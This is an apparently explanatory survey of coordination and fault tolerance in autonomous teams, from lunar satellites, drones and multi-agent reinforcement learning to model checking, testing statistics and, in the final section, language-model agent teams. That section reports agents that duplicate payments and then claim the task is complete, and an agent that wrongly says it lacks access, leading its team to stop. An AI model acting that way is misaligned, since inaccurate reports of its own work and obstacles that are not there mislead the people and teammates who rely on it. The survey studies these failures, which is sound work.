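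Satellites A and B orbit the Moon and listen for distress calls from rovers. In each shift, a satellite is either on duty, which drains its battery, or off duty, which recharges it. At least one must always be on duty, and a dead satellite counts as off duty. Each sends the other one heartbeat message per shift, and the link loses one in ten. A working satellite has a 1% chance of dying in each shift, and nobody can repair a dead one.

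### A shared goal without shared information

The *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, describes agents that share a goal but see different things. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define its parts, which for the two satellites could be:

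- **Agents:** A and B.
- **States:** both work, only A works, only B works, or neither does.
- **Actions:** be on duty or off duty in the next shift.
- **Transition probabilities:** a working satellite dies with probability 1%, and a dead one stays dead with probability 1.
- **Observations:** a satellite hears the other's heartbeat with probability 90% if the other works, and never if it is dead.
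- **Rewards:** 1 point for each shift in which somebody listens, minus 0.2 for each satellite on duty, to account for battery wear.
- **Horizon:** the number of shifts in the mission.

Researchers model a permanent fault as an *absorbing state*, which a machine can't leave once it enters. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021), a lost agent stays in that state whatever action it chooses, and its actions no longer affect anything else. If a satellite has a 1% chance of failing permanently in each shift, it has a 37% chance of lasting 100 shifts and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500.

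A can use the model to calculate the chance that B is dead when its heartbeats stop arriving. If B's heartbeat arrived in the last shift but not in this one, that chance is about 9%. It rises to 53% after two missing heartbeats and 92% after three. With these rewards, A should give up a scheduled rest once the chance exceeds 20%, which happens after the second missing heartbeat.

Real links are less simple. *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026) describes satellite networks whose links come and go and differ in capacity, delay and reliability. These networks have a *contact plan*, which lists the predictable opportunities to communicate. If the plan shows that the Moon will block the link for three shifts, A can infer nothing from three missing heartbeats, and the chance that B is dead is only about 3%.

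No plan can guarantee success when a machine cannot distinguish between situations that require different actions. Suppose A's battery is so low that it must rest if B is alive but listen if B is dead. If A hears nothing from B, it cannot tell which is true. *Global Coherence* (2026) shows that when *k* situations look identical and no action is right in more than one of them, even random choice cannot guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*. A faces two such situations, so its limit is one half.

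### Why the best plan is so hard to find

A complete plan gives each satellite an action for every sequence of heartbeats it might hear or miss. For three shifts there are seven such sequences, including the empty one at the start, so each satellite has 2⁷ = 128 possible plans and the pair has 128² = 16,384 combinations of plans. For ten shifts, the pair has about 10⁶¹⁶ combinations.

Good algorithms can skip most of these plans, but Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem remains hard in general. For two or more agents, deciding whether some joint plan earns at least a given reward is *NEXP-complete*, which means it is among the hardest yes-or-no problems for which a correct guess can be checked in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. In the worst case, the time needed probably grows doubly exponentially,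 as the number of plans does.

The proof turns a known hard problem about tiling a floor into a problem for two agents. The floor has *n* by *n* squares, and rules limit which types of tile may lie next to each other. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two answers break a rule. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so they can be certain of never losing a point only if both follow the same valid design for the entire floor. When *n* = 1,024, picking the two squares takes only 40 coin flips, but the design contains more than a million tiles.

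A single agent that sees the full state can find its best plan in polynomial time. If it sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably much harder but still easier than the team's problem. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the complexity rises to NEXP for a team because its members have no common belief about the state. Machine A can calculate the probability that machine B is dead, but it can't determine which of its heartbeats B has missed, so it can't calculate what B believes about A.

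A channel that made every observation public would reduce the team's problem to that of a single agent, but an unreliable link doesn't do this. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not lower the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied. This is compatible with the single-agent reduction because agents that are penalized for sending messages won't share everything.

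Bernstein's result concerns the worst case, and some problems are easier, such as coordinating two satellites that take turns. Goldman and Zilberstein found useful classes of team problems that algorithms can solve optimally in polynomial time. Designers can try to build a team whose problem falls into one of these classes, for example by keeping the agents' movements and observations independent of one another.

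### Teams that learn by trial and error

Researchers use *multi-agent reinforcement learning* to find a good plan instead of the best one. The agents act in a simulation, often for millions of steps, and a program adjusts their behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. The program usually has information about the whole team during training, but afterwards each agent has to act on its own observations.

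Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this leaves a "recoverability gap". If conditions change after training, the team has no channel through which to realign, and more training cannot create one. They propose a coordinator that sees the overall state and sends out new roles or goals from time to time. Their proposal is meant for warehouses and data centres, where the operator already monitors everything, and they accept the usual method where communication is unreliable. They also point out that standard benchmarks use short trials and report the final score, not how well a team recovers after a change.

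A learned plan comes without a proof that it is safe. One warning sign is disagreement between agents about the reward they expect. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) give the example of two agents with a common reward, one expecting a total of 100 from a situation and the other only 20. In most of the settings they tried, starting from such situations exposed more failures than existing search methods did. They define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent acting badly, but their experiments count low rewards, which can have either cause.

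### How restarts teach the wrong caution

Training normally consists of *episodes*, trials that end after a failure or a fixed time and then restart from a fresh state. This can make an agent too cautious or too willing to take risks.

Training agents in short episodes that restart after a failure can make them too bold. Suppose a satellite earns 0.8 points per shift, and a risky action would earn 5 more but has a 1% chance of destroying the satellite. In a training episode of 100 shifts, destruction loses at most 80 points, an average loss of 0.8, so the action is worthwhile. In a mission of 5,000 shifts, destruction could lose 4,000 points, an average loss of 40, which far exceeds the gain. Agents become bolder still if training also counts the rewards they earn after a restart. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*,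 trained simulated walking robots that lost 10 points for a fall and then started again. These robots outscored ones trained in ordinary episodes, partly because they accepted more falls, which is sensible when someone will pick the robot up.

Restarts can also make agents too cautious. If an agent's rewards stop when it dies, it gets no credit for what its teammates achieve afterwards. A satellite trained this way might not use the last of its battery to relay a message that would save the mission. Cohen and colleagues call this the *posthumous credit assignment* problem. Their method's estimate of future reward covers whichever agents are still active, so a lost agent's earlier actions still get credit.

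If training restarts as soon as one member fails, the survivors never practise carrying on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) let the episode continue. In their simulation, drones collect data from sensors on the ground, and some drones disappear for good during the mission. A team trained only with five members did much worse as losses became more frequent. A team trained with anywhere from one to eight members collected all the data in over 99% of missions, with or without losses. Adding losses to the training brought no consistent benefit. But the researchers trained each version only once, and their drones know immediately when a teammate has gone, which is the hard part for satellites A and B.

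Exposure to faults did help in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A second program learns which agent to disrupt and when, and takes over that agent's actions. It receives a penalty for each disruption, so it disrupts agents when doing so hurts the team most. Without the penalty, the team would face constant disruption and learn to be too cautious. In a traffic simulation, the program concentrated on intersections and on entry and exit points. The two studies' results may differ because Lamenza's drones vanish, while these agents stay and misbehave. Agents that stayed and misbehaved were also the more harmful failure in Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm.

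### Learning without restarts

All of these teams still restart between episodes. Research on learning without any resets mostly concerns single machines, and its results are discouraging. Wan and colleagues compared standard algorithms on five simulated robots with and without occasional random resets, and most did significantly better with them. They found two reasons:

- **Resets free an agent that is stuck.** A humanoid robot spent long periods in nearly the same poor position, although it was physically able to leave it.
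- **Resets keep an agent in familiar territory.** The recorded angle of a swimming robot drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the robot kept meeting numbers it had never seen. When the researchers wrapped the angle back into a single turn, three of the four algorithms improved severalfold.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) varied how easily a simulated robot could enter a state it could not leave. In one task, a robot arm moves an object on a table, and an object that falls off is out of reach for good. As the target moved closer to the edge, the share of trials that ended this way rose from 10% to 95% for robots that learned without resets, but stayed at zero for robots that learned with them. When the researchers added a shelf that caught the object within reach, objects left the table just as often, but no trial ended in permanent failure. This is good evidence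 that irreversibility, not the difficulty of the task, caused the rise in permanent failures.

In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's tasks, two arms pass an object across a gap that neither can reach into. If they drop it there, both are permanently stuck. The researchers call this a multi-agent deadlock, although neither arm is waiting for the other.

They also tried a monitor that takes control when recovery starts to look doubtful. In a navigation task, it cut permanent failures from 63% to zero when the hazard was moderate, but it barely helped when the hazard was severe. In the table task, it predicted falls accurately but could not prevent them, because the object was already sliding and the arm couldn't get in front of it.

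Other methods train the robot to undo its own mistakes. *CRONOS* (2026) limited every method to 1,000 resets and found that forcing a reset whenever the scene became unrecoverable worked better than learned ways of resetting it.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* why learning alone is not enough when actions cannot be undone. If one of two untried actions leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever, an agent with no other information cannot tell which is which, and it gets only one try. The researchers prove that an agent can learn to do nearly as well as a mentor if it asks for help in unfamiliar situations and can generalise to similar ones. The agent needs to ask less and less often. But since someone has to answer, a team beyond contact would have to do this part of its learning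 before launch.

### Supervisors and a lost drone

*Discrete-event models* describe a system as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another, without probabilities. In *supervisory control*, a program called a supervisor can forbid some events, such as "A goes off duty", but not uncontrollable ones, such as "A dies". An algorithm works out which events to forbid so that the system never reaches a bad state, or shows that no supervisor can guarantee this.

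For the two satellites, the strict requirement is nearly useless. If A dies while B is resting, nobody is on duty, so the supervisor has to forbid either satellite ever to rest. Even then, two deaths would violate the requirement. If at most one satellite dies, the supervisor can meet a weaker requirement, that any gap in listening last less than two shifts, by putting the resting satellite on duty as soon as it misses a heartbeat from the other. The supervisor has to act on the first missing heartbeat because B might be dead, even though in the earlier calculation A could ignore it because B was probably alive.

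Burns, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems*, use such a model to bring a lost drone back to its swarm. They note that most earlier recovery methods of this kind make assumptions that do not suit swarms, for example that the system can return to its initial state. Their method starts from whatever the drone still knows, which is a set of zones it might be in. It treats recovery as a game:

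1. The supervisor chooses which events to allow, such as searching for the northern border of the zone.
2. The drone and its surroundings then produce any event that is possible in at least one of the zones.
3. The supervisor updates the set of possible zones and chooses again.
4. The algorithm discards every choice that could lead to an unsafe zone. If a winning strategy remains, the drone follows it. Otherwise the drone is not recoverable.

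Burns and colleagues simulated ten drones, one of them lost, on a map of 25 zones with the swarm in the middle and a no-fly area around the outside. In two of the zones, a drone may drift into the no-fly area without noticing. They tried four sets of possible starting zones, and the algorithm found a safe strategy for three. A drone in zone 1 took 38 seconds to return if it knew it was in zone 1 or 2, but 110 seconds if it might be in zone 1, 6 or 11. In the fourth case, the drone could have been anywhere in the top row, and it stayed where it was because no move was certain to be safe.

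Once back in the central zone, the lost drone waits for the swarm to pass and rejoins it. The method needs neither a reset nor outside help, but the simulations covered only one lost drone at a time. The computation needed to find a strategy grows exponentially with the number of states and events, and nobody has yet shown that a drone could perform it on board during a flight.

### Checking every state

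A model checker examines every state that a given design can reach. If it finds a bad one, it returns the sequence of events that leads there. Suppose the satellites hand over duty by message. The one on duty sends "your turn", repeats it if no answer comes, and rests only when the other has answered "I'm on duty". This copes with lost messages, but a checker that also allows late ones would find this sequence:

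1. A sends "your turn" twice because the first answer is slow. B goes on duty and answers both messages.
2. The first answer arrives and A rests. The second is still on its way.
3. B later hands the duty back to A in the same way and rests.
4. A sends "your turn" again, and this time the message is lost.
5. The old second answer arrives. A takes it for a new one and rests, so both satellites are off duty.

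The problem occurs even though nothing has broken. Numbering the handovers fixes it, because A can then recognise an old answer. But a checker that modelled only lost messages on the link would have passed the original rule.

The number of states is another limit. Ten agents with ten states each have ten billion joint states. At 100 bytes per state, listing them takes a terabyte, and messages in transit multiply the number. If the agents are interchangeable, the checker only has to record how many are in each state, which leaves 92,378 combinations. This is called *symmetry reduction*. It only partly works if the agents have different roles or use serial numbers to decide who gives way, although serial numbers help prevent livelock.

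Probabilistic methods calculate or estimate how likely a failure is. Some calculate the exact probability, which still requires accounting for all the states. *Statistical model checking* runs random simulations instead, so the number of runs it needs does not depend on the number of states. About 30,000 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000 per run. If the five-step sequence above is rarer than that, it may well not occur in any of those runs.

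NASA researchers including Christopher Rouff, Michael Hinchey and Walt Truszkowski faced the problem of size when modelling ANTS, a proposed swarm of about a thousand tiny spacecraft that would explore the asteroid belt. In 2004 they published partial descriptions of the swarm in four formal languages. No single language let them both describe everything they needed and predict behaviour that arises only from the spacecraft's interactions, so they proposed combining features of all four. The study is therefore better evidence about the tools available at the time than about the safety of such a swarm.

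### Unsafe commands without a broken part

Traditional hazard analysis often starts with a broken part and asks what would follow. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, starts with the commands that control a system. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what, including people, and then ask how each command could be unsafe. For the command "go off duty", the four standard questions give these answers:

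| How could the command be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| It isn't given when needed | A never rests, and its battery runs flat during its next turn |
| It is given when it shouldn't be | A rests while B is off duty or dead |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A rests before B's receiver has warmed up |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A is still resting when B's turn ends |

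The analysts then look for reasons why a controller might do each of these things. A part may be broken, or the controller may have wrong information about the situation. For example, A may still list B as on duty because B reported this at the start of the shift, although operators on Earth have since told B to restart for a software update. Both satellites and the operators have followed their instructions. Similarly, in Amazon's outage of October 2025, the clean-up program deleted a plan that it had wrongly classified as out of use.

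STPA needs no list of states and no probabilities, so analysts can apply it before any software exists. It also covers the people on the ground, whom the other models usually omit. However, it doesn't prove anything about the system or estimate how likely a scenario is, and it misses any scenario that the analysts don't think of. A model checker would have found the late answer in the handover example without anyone suspecting it, provided that someone had thought to include late messages in the model.

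## How can such teams be tested before they are out of reach?

Model checking covers every state of a simplified model of a team. Engineers can test the real team, with its full software and real radios, in only a small fraction of the situations it might face. They can test a single spacecraft reasonably well by putting it in a vacuum chamber, feeding its sensors false signals and disabling its parts one by one. But a team can fail even if every member passes these tests, because many team failures occur only when two or more machines are in particular states at the same moment.

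If a team has 60 spacecraft and each can suffer ten types of fault, there are 600 possible single faults. Two faults can combine in 600 × 599 / 2 = 179,700 ways, and three in nearly 36 million. If each test takes an hour, which is plausible for hardware that runs at normal speed, testing every pair would take more than 20 years. Timing multiplies the cases, since a radio that fails just before a vote may do different harm from one that fails just after. With only 100 possible gaps between the faults in each pair, there are about 18 million cases.

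Testers can take shortcuts, but these can miss failures. If all 60 craft were interchangeable, only the types of fault would matter, and the number of pairs to test would fall to 100. In a real formation, however, it also matters whether the two broken craft are neighbours, or whether one relays the other's messages. Testers can also put several faults into one run. A run with six faults contains 15 pairs, so about 12,000 runs could cover every pair. But the six faults may hide one another or overwhelm the team, and testers can't tell from a failed run which pair was responsible.

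### What a hundred clean runs prove

Testers who can't try every case can draw cases at random and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. After *n* runs with no failures, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make that result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

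After 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 3%. If each run stands for a day of the mission, a daily rate of 3% would ruin about 35% of two-week missions. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. If engineers then fix the bug, the earlier runs strictly no longer count, because they tested different software.

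Test runs may not be independent. Suppose the 100 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated ten times each, and the scenario almost entirely determines whether the team fails. The testers have then effectively run only ten trials, and the bound is about 26%. The test cases also have to resemble what the team will meet on its mission. If all the runs use one simulator, they share its mistakes, and adding more runs won't remove them.

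### Breaking a simulated team

Small assumptions in a simulation can greatly affect its results. In *Investigating Low-Altitude Constellations of Ad-Hoc Lunar PNT System for Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy*, Kim, Kempa and colleagues simulated 100 satellites around the Moon that work out their positions by measuring distances and relative speeds to one another. In some runs each satellite could use all available measurements. In others it could measure to only two partners at a time, because small satellites have few antennas. Either a central computer or the satellites themselves combined the measurements. The researchers tried two groups of settings. The second had much noisier measurements and updated the positions every five minutes instead of ten. The table gives the median position error over seven simulated days.

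| Who combines the measurements | Measurements | First settings | Second settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central computer | All | 42 m | 262 m |
| Central computer | Two partners | 1,974 km | 371 m |
| The satellites | All | 404 m | 347 m |
| The satellites | Two partners | 1,857 km | 587 m |

An engineer who tested only the ideal case in the first row would choose the first settings, which are six times as accurate there. With two antennas per satellite, the same settings give the typical satellite a position error larger than the Moon's radius. Because the assumed noise and the update interval changed together, the results don't show which of them mattered. All the satellites and measurements were also perfectly reliable in these runs.

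*Fault injection* drops that last assumption by causing faults on purpose. Daniel Reynolds, Kerri Cahoy and Olivier de Weck of MIT used it in a paper for the *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Multi-Agent Systems in Space*, edited by Zilberstein, Picard and Chien (2026). They simulated 500 satellites and six ground stations, removed all but 146 satellites and two stations, and then added 101 urgent tasks concentrated in one region. The remaining satellites chose their own tasks, guided by a broadcast map of where work was most needed. They completed all the urgent tasks on time and 1,508 of 1,618 tasks overall.

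This is encouraging, but it is only one stress scenario, and the lost satellites disappear completely. In Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm, robots whose motors had failed but which kept signalling did far more harm than robots that had failed completely. A test that only removes members therefore misses some of the worst cases.

Software can help draw up the list of faults to inject. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* describes how Qualtech Systems used software to turn a design model of the planned HelioSwarm mission into tables of failure modes and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. The software also recommends where to place sensors so that the craft can detect its faults. Such lists cover broken parts systematically but are less likely to include a case in which two working programs interfere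 with each other, as happened at Amazon in October 2025.

Most runs of random injection test cases that the team handles easily. An automated search uses the result of each run to choose a harder case for the next. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied such a search, called *adaptive stress testing*, to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that issues climb or descend instructions to the pilots of converging aircraft. The search controlled the chance events in a simulator, such as how the pilots responded. It gave higher scores to sequences of events that were more probable and that brought the aircraft closer together. It found sequences that led to near-collisions in encounters of two and of three aircraft.

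A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Its runs are not random samples, so the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, and it may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

### Real computers, simulated space

*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects real flight hardware to a simulated environment. This is routine for one spacecraft but expensive for several. Kimmel, Paletta and colleagues point out in *Testing Methodology for Spacecraft Precision Formation Flying Missions* that most university laboratories can imitate GPS signals for only one satellite at a time. Their method comes from VISORS, a mission whose two craft must control their relative position to within tens of millimetres. Engineers put one craft's hardware on a bench and play it a recording of its partner's transmissions. They record everything the craft sends and play that back when they test the partner.

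A recording can't react, a drawback that Kimmel and colleagues acknowledge. If the craft on the bench backs away, its recorded partner carries on as before. Two craft that would dodge each other for ever could therefore pass this test, because a livelock happens only when both craft respond. Kimmel and colleagues leave the final adjustments to the first phase of the mission, when both craft are in orbit and can respond to each other.

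In NASA's lunar navigation study, by contrast, members could react to one another because engineers at Ames filled test racks with 100 spacecraft computers. The orbits were simulated. Adams and Frank (2024), in *The Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA)*, explain that a satellite improves its position estimate by exchanging signals with another, and that the two must point antennas at each other at the same time. If satellite A points at B while B points at C, A gets no measurement. The software estimates how uncertain each satellite's position would remain after measuring with each possible partner, then searches for the set of pairs with the least total uncertainty.

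Over two years, the engineers ran nearly 100 tests in low and high lunar orbits, and NASA concluded that a swarm of up to 60 spacecraft is "feasible". Its accounts of the study list no injected faults and do not define "feasible", which might mean that the computers finished their calculations in time, that the position errors stayed acceptable, or both. Without a pass mark, the figure of 60 is weak evidence of how such a swarm would handle problems.

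Kim and colleagues cite an earlier simulation from the same project in which the design was highly robust to temporary and permanent communication failures. But that simulation was of satellites in high, stable orbits, where earlier studies used 21 craft. The low-orbit runs with 100 craft included no failures. So the project has some evidence about faults and some about team size, but apparently much less about faults in large teams.

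Even if all 100 rack tests were independent and successful, they would only put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. They were also too few to test each of the 600 single faults in the example above separately. NASA planned a second round of tests starting in 2026, with larger swarms and computers that could later be used in flight.

Benz's *Starling CubeSat Swarm* lists emulating the radio network in the laboratory as "a challenge" among the mission's lessons. Engineers can add delays and losses to a laboratory network, but they have to choose the amount and timing, which in orbit depend on distance, antenna direction and interference. In flight, Starling's radios reached further than expected, but large file transfers proved unreliable. The satellites also looked dimmer than expected in each other's navigation cameras, which limits how far apart a swarm can be if it navigates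 by sight.

### Quarries and orbits

Field trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, because the terrain and radios are real. Astrobotic, a company that builds lunar landers, and Carnegie Mellon University tested a navigation system for rover teams in a quarry. Several mobile machines shared position data over a low-bandwidth network while sensors dropped out and machines joined or left the team. Astrobotic reports that the system located each machine in real time, far more accurately than the machine's own motion measurements did. The company is describing its own product, but the trial varied the conditions that such a test should vary. CADRE's ground tests also used prototype rovers on imitation lunar ground.

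In a quarry test, people are always nearby. If somebody lifts a stuck rover free and the trial continues, the result shows how the team performs with human help. Testers who want to know how it would perform out of reach have to count each rescue as a failure.

A trial in orbit is more realistic still, and operators can step in if it goes badly. Starling's DSA experiment was well suited to such a trial because a bad decision did no harm. Cramer, Cellucci and colleagues, in *Design and Testing of Autonomous Distributed Space Systems*, had planned to download the complete GPS data so that engineers could compare each choice with the best possible plan. The records also exposed smaller errors. Once, when the spacecraft failed to agree, one of the plans assigned a GPS satellite that was out of view, and the next cycle corrected it.

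Before launch, Adams and colleagues prepared a series of scenarios, each meant to verify one requirement or measure one quantity, and checked them on a simulated swarm. During a rehearsal, the human team was asked to shift its timetable by 15 minutes. This took enormous effort because each timeline contained more than 300 commands, so the engineers wrote a scheduling tool. Once in orbit, the swarm took longer than planned to get working. The scenarios soon stopped being useful for deciding what to do next, though they still showed how much remained unproven.

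The original plan also called for frequent live contact with the satellites during the experiment. Changes in how the mission was run ruled this out, so the software ran on Fridays and Saturdays and people analysed the results on Mondays and Tuesdays. This schedule happened to be a better rehearsal for a mission beyond reach than the original plan. NASA operators could still help when one satellite's radio failed. They sent it commands through another satellite, although the large DSA update never got through.

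### Can simulated success justify a launch?

One argument for relying on simulation is that other tests cannot provide enough operating time. It would take about 142 team-years of flight without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a team has at least a 90% chance of surviving a five-year mission. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center did a similar calculation for aircraft software that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testing one system to that standard would take more than 300,000 years, and they concluded that tests cannot establish such low failure rates.

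Simulating years of operation is easier than running real machines for that long, and simulations can include faults that nobody would inflict on a real satellite. Before Starling flew, its engineers found in simulation that changes within a cycle would break consensus, and this later happened in orbit. In their survey of swarms, Adams and colleagues say that operators' confidence in a swarm depends on how detailed and broad its testing has been, but they also want formal proof that it will behave as expected.

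More runs can't reveal what the simulator leaves out. Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that their simulator lacks some effect that would ruin the mission. The simulated team never encounters that effect, so its runs succeed whether or not the effect exists in space, and the chance is still 5% after a million clean runs. Mistakes that the simulator shares with the flight software are especially hard to detect. If a simulator had contained the same wrong conversion as ROMEO's software, their results would have matched and the error would not have shown up.

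This objection seems decisive against any claim about how reliable a team is, unless engineers have separate grounds to trust the simulator. It is much weaker when engineers use simulation to find failures, because they can check whether a simulated failure could really happen. To judge how far to trust a simulator, engineers can write down its predictions before each bench test, field trial or flight and count how often they were right. Starling's record would be mixed, since simulation predicted the lapses in agreement but engineers encountered the file-size limit in flight.

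### What standards ask for, and what would be enough

Current standards leave much of this to the project. NASA's 2022 software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D, let a project validate its software on either the target hardware or a high-fidelity simulation. They also require that any simulation tools used to qualify flight software be validated and accredited, which partly answers the objection about shared mistakes. For safety-critical components, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A rule for entering a crossing could pass all these tests and still deadlock four rovers, because each rover's copy of the code does what its programmer intended.

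The European space safety standard, ECSS-Q-ST-40C, does address combinations of failures. A single failure must not have critical or catastrophic consequences, and a combination of two independent failures must not have catastrophic ones. But "catastrophic" mainly covers harm to people, launch sites or the environment, so losing an uncrewed team at the Moon would not normally qualify. Neither document specifies how many test runs a coordinating team should complete, or at what team sizes.

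If a team can't be recalled, it makes sense to start with the actions that can't be undone. Designers can put the limits on fuel use, close approaches and the expulsion of members into a runtime monitor and check it exhaustively. Most failures in the rest of the software would then cause delays rather than the loss of machines. Testers should freeze that software, state in advance what counts as a failure, and then run it with each fault on its own, with the pairs of faults that an automated search finds most dangerous, and at every size to which the team might shrink. The faults need to include members that partly fail and messages that arrive late, as well as members that fail completely.

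After that, the team needs to rehearse isolation. With the team still in a reachable orbit, operators would stop sending commands for as long as the real mission would be cut off, switch off a member without warning the others, and intervene only to prevent a permanent loss. No fleet has publicly passed such a test. A single clean rehearsal would rule out only failure rates above 95%, so it could not establish reliability by itself. But it would test the simulator's predictions under the conditions that matter most, and the case for launching depends largely on that simulator.

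## Do teams of language-model agents fail in the same ways?

A language model only produces text, so another program has to turn that text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the *harness*. It runs a loop in which the model plans a step and the harness carries it out with a tool, such as a web browser or a payment system, then returns the result to the model. A team consists of several agents that work this way, often copies of one model with different instructions. For example, one agent might plan a batch of customer refunds, a second look up the records, a third make the payments and a fourth check the results. The agents coordinate through messages, shared files and sometimes a memory that lasts from one run to the next.

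People can usually stop all four agents and restart them together, which nobody can do with four satellites around the Moon. But a restart doesn't take back an email, recover deleted data that nobody backed up, or return money that has left the account. It may not remove the error either. If the saved memory wrongly lists customer 14 as paid, the next run starts with the same mistake, like a satellite that restores a bad checkpoint. Wiping the memory would also erase the correct records of who has been paid.

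Nobody seems to have measured how often saved errors cause trouble in teams that run for days. The team experiments described here end after one task or a limited number of rounds.

### Paying twice

Suppose the payment agent sends a refund and gets no reply. The request may have failed, it may have succeeded but the reply got lost, or it may still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in such situations using simulated services and recorded every action that took effect. The agents worked alone, but a team faces the same uncertainty whenever a member acts. The table shows how often four of the models caused an action to happen twice.

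| Model | A check shows what happened | The request is still on its way | The network delivers the request twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |

GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, completed only 87% of its planned tests, but the missing tests are too few to explain the gap in the first column. The best newer models check the records before retrying. This doesn't help when the request is still on its way, because the records look the same as if it had failed. An agent that always retries after an apparent failure will sometimes pay twice. A better model can't remove this difficulty, which is similar to the two generals problem.

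Waiting before checking works if the delay is short and known. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of cases. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%.

A better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it retries. The service acts on each key only once. When every service accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Numbered handovers protect two satellites from an old reply in a similar way.

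When the agents had no way to check, the strongest models asked a human for help in 87% of cases. They then duplicated 13% of actions, compared with about 30% when they could check for themselves. A team that is out of contact with humans can't ask for help. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a teammate that relied on its report would not notice the duplicate.

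### What went wrong in 2025

Research on why these teams fail often starts from MAST, a classification of failures that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected 1,642 traces, which are complete logs of a team's work, from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. Experts studied 150 traces and identified 14 types of failure. Their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the full collection.

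The teams failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework. The labelled failures fell into three groups:

- **System design, about 44%.** Agents repeated steps (16%), didn't recognise when to stop (12%) or departed from the task (12%).
- **Misalignment between agents, about 32%.** For example, agents didn't ask for information they needed (7%) or ignored what another agent had told them (2%).
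- **Checking, about 24%.** Teams stopped too early, or checked their results badly or not at all.

These figures are for models of that time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and are percentages of the labelled failures, not of the runs. The largest item in the second group, at 13%, is an agent whose actions don't match its reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Without that item, only about 19% of the failures clearly involve exchanges between agents.

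It is harder to agree on which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they held responsible. Only 16.2% of the steps marked by at least one annotator were marked by all three.

### Newer models, familiar failures

Nobody seems to have repeated MAST's count with current models, so the change in the overall failure rate is hard to judge. In *BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), teams built on GPT-5.6 Terra or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at 31–53% of tasks when they had no extra help. That is lower than most of MAST's range, but the tasks were different. Evidence of improvement is clearer for narrower skills, such as checking records before repeating a payment.

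Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, examined more than 2,500 runs with models that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had private files. The researchers found 20 types of failure, and several resemble those of other machines:

- Lead agents submitted their work before others had replied, especially in large teams. Their messaging tools couldn't distinguish a slow reply from a deadlock, just as satellite A can't distinguish a dead neighbour from a lost link.
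- Some teams kept asking one another for information and never submitted anything, which is a livelock.
- Some agents acted on approvals that had expired, much as one of Amazon's programs applied an outdated plan in October 2025.

No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one pattern, an agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, and the whole team accepted this and stopped trying. Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur, not how often, so their results can't show a trend since 2025. But newer models evidently still don't check one another's claims unprompted.

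### Agreeing on a number

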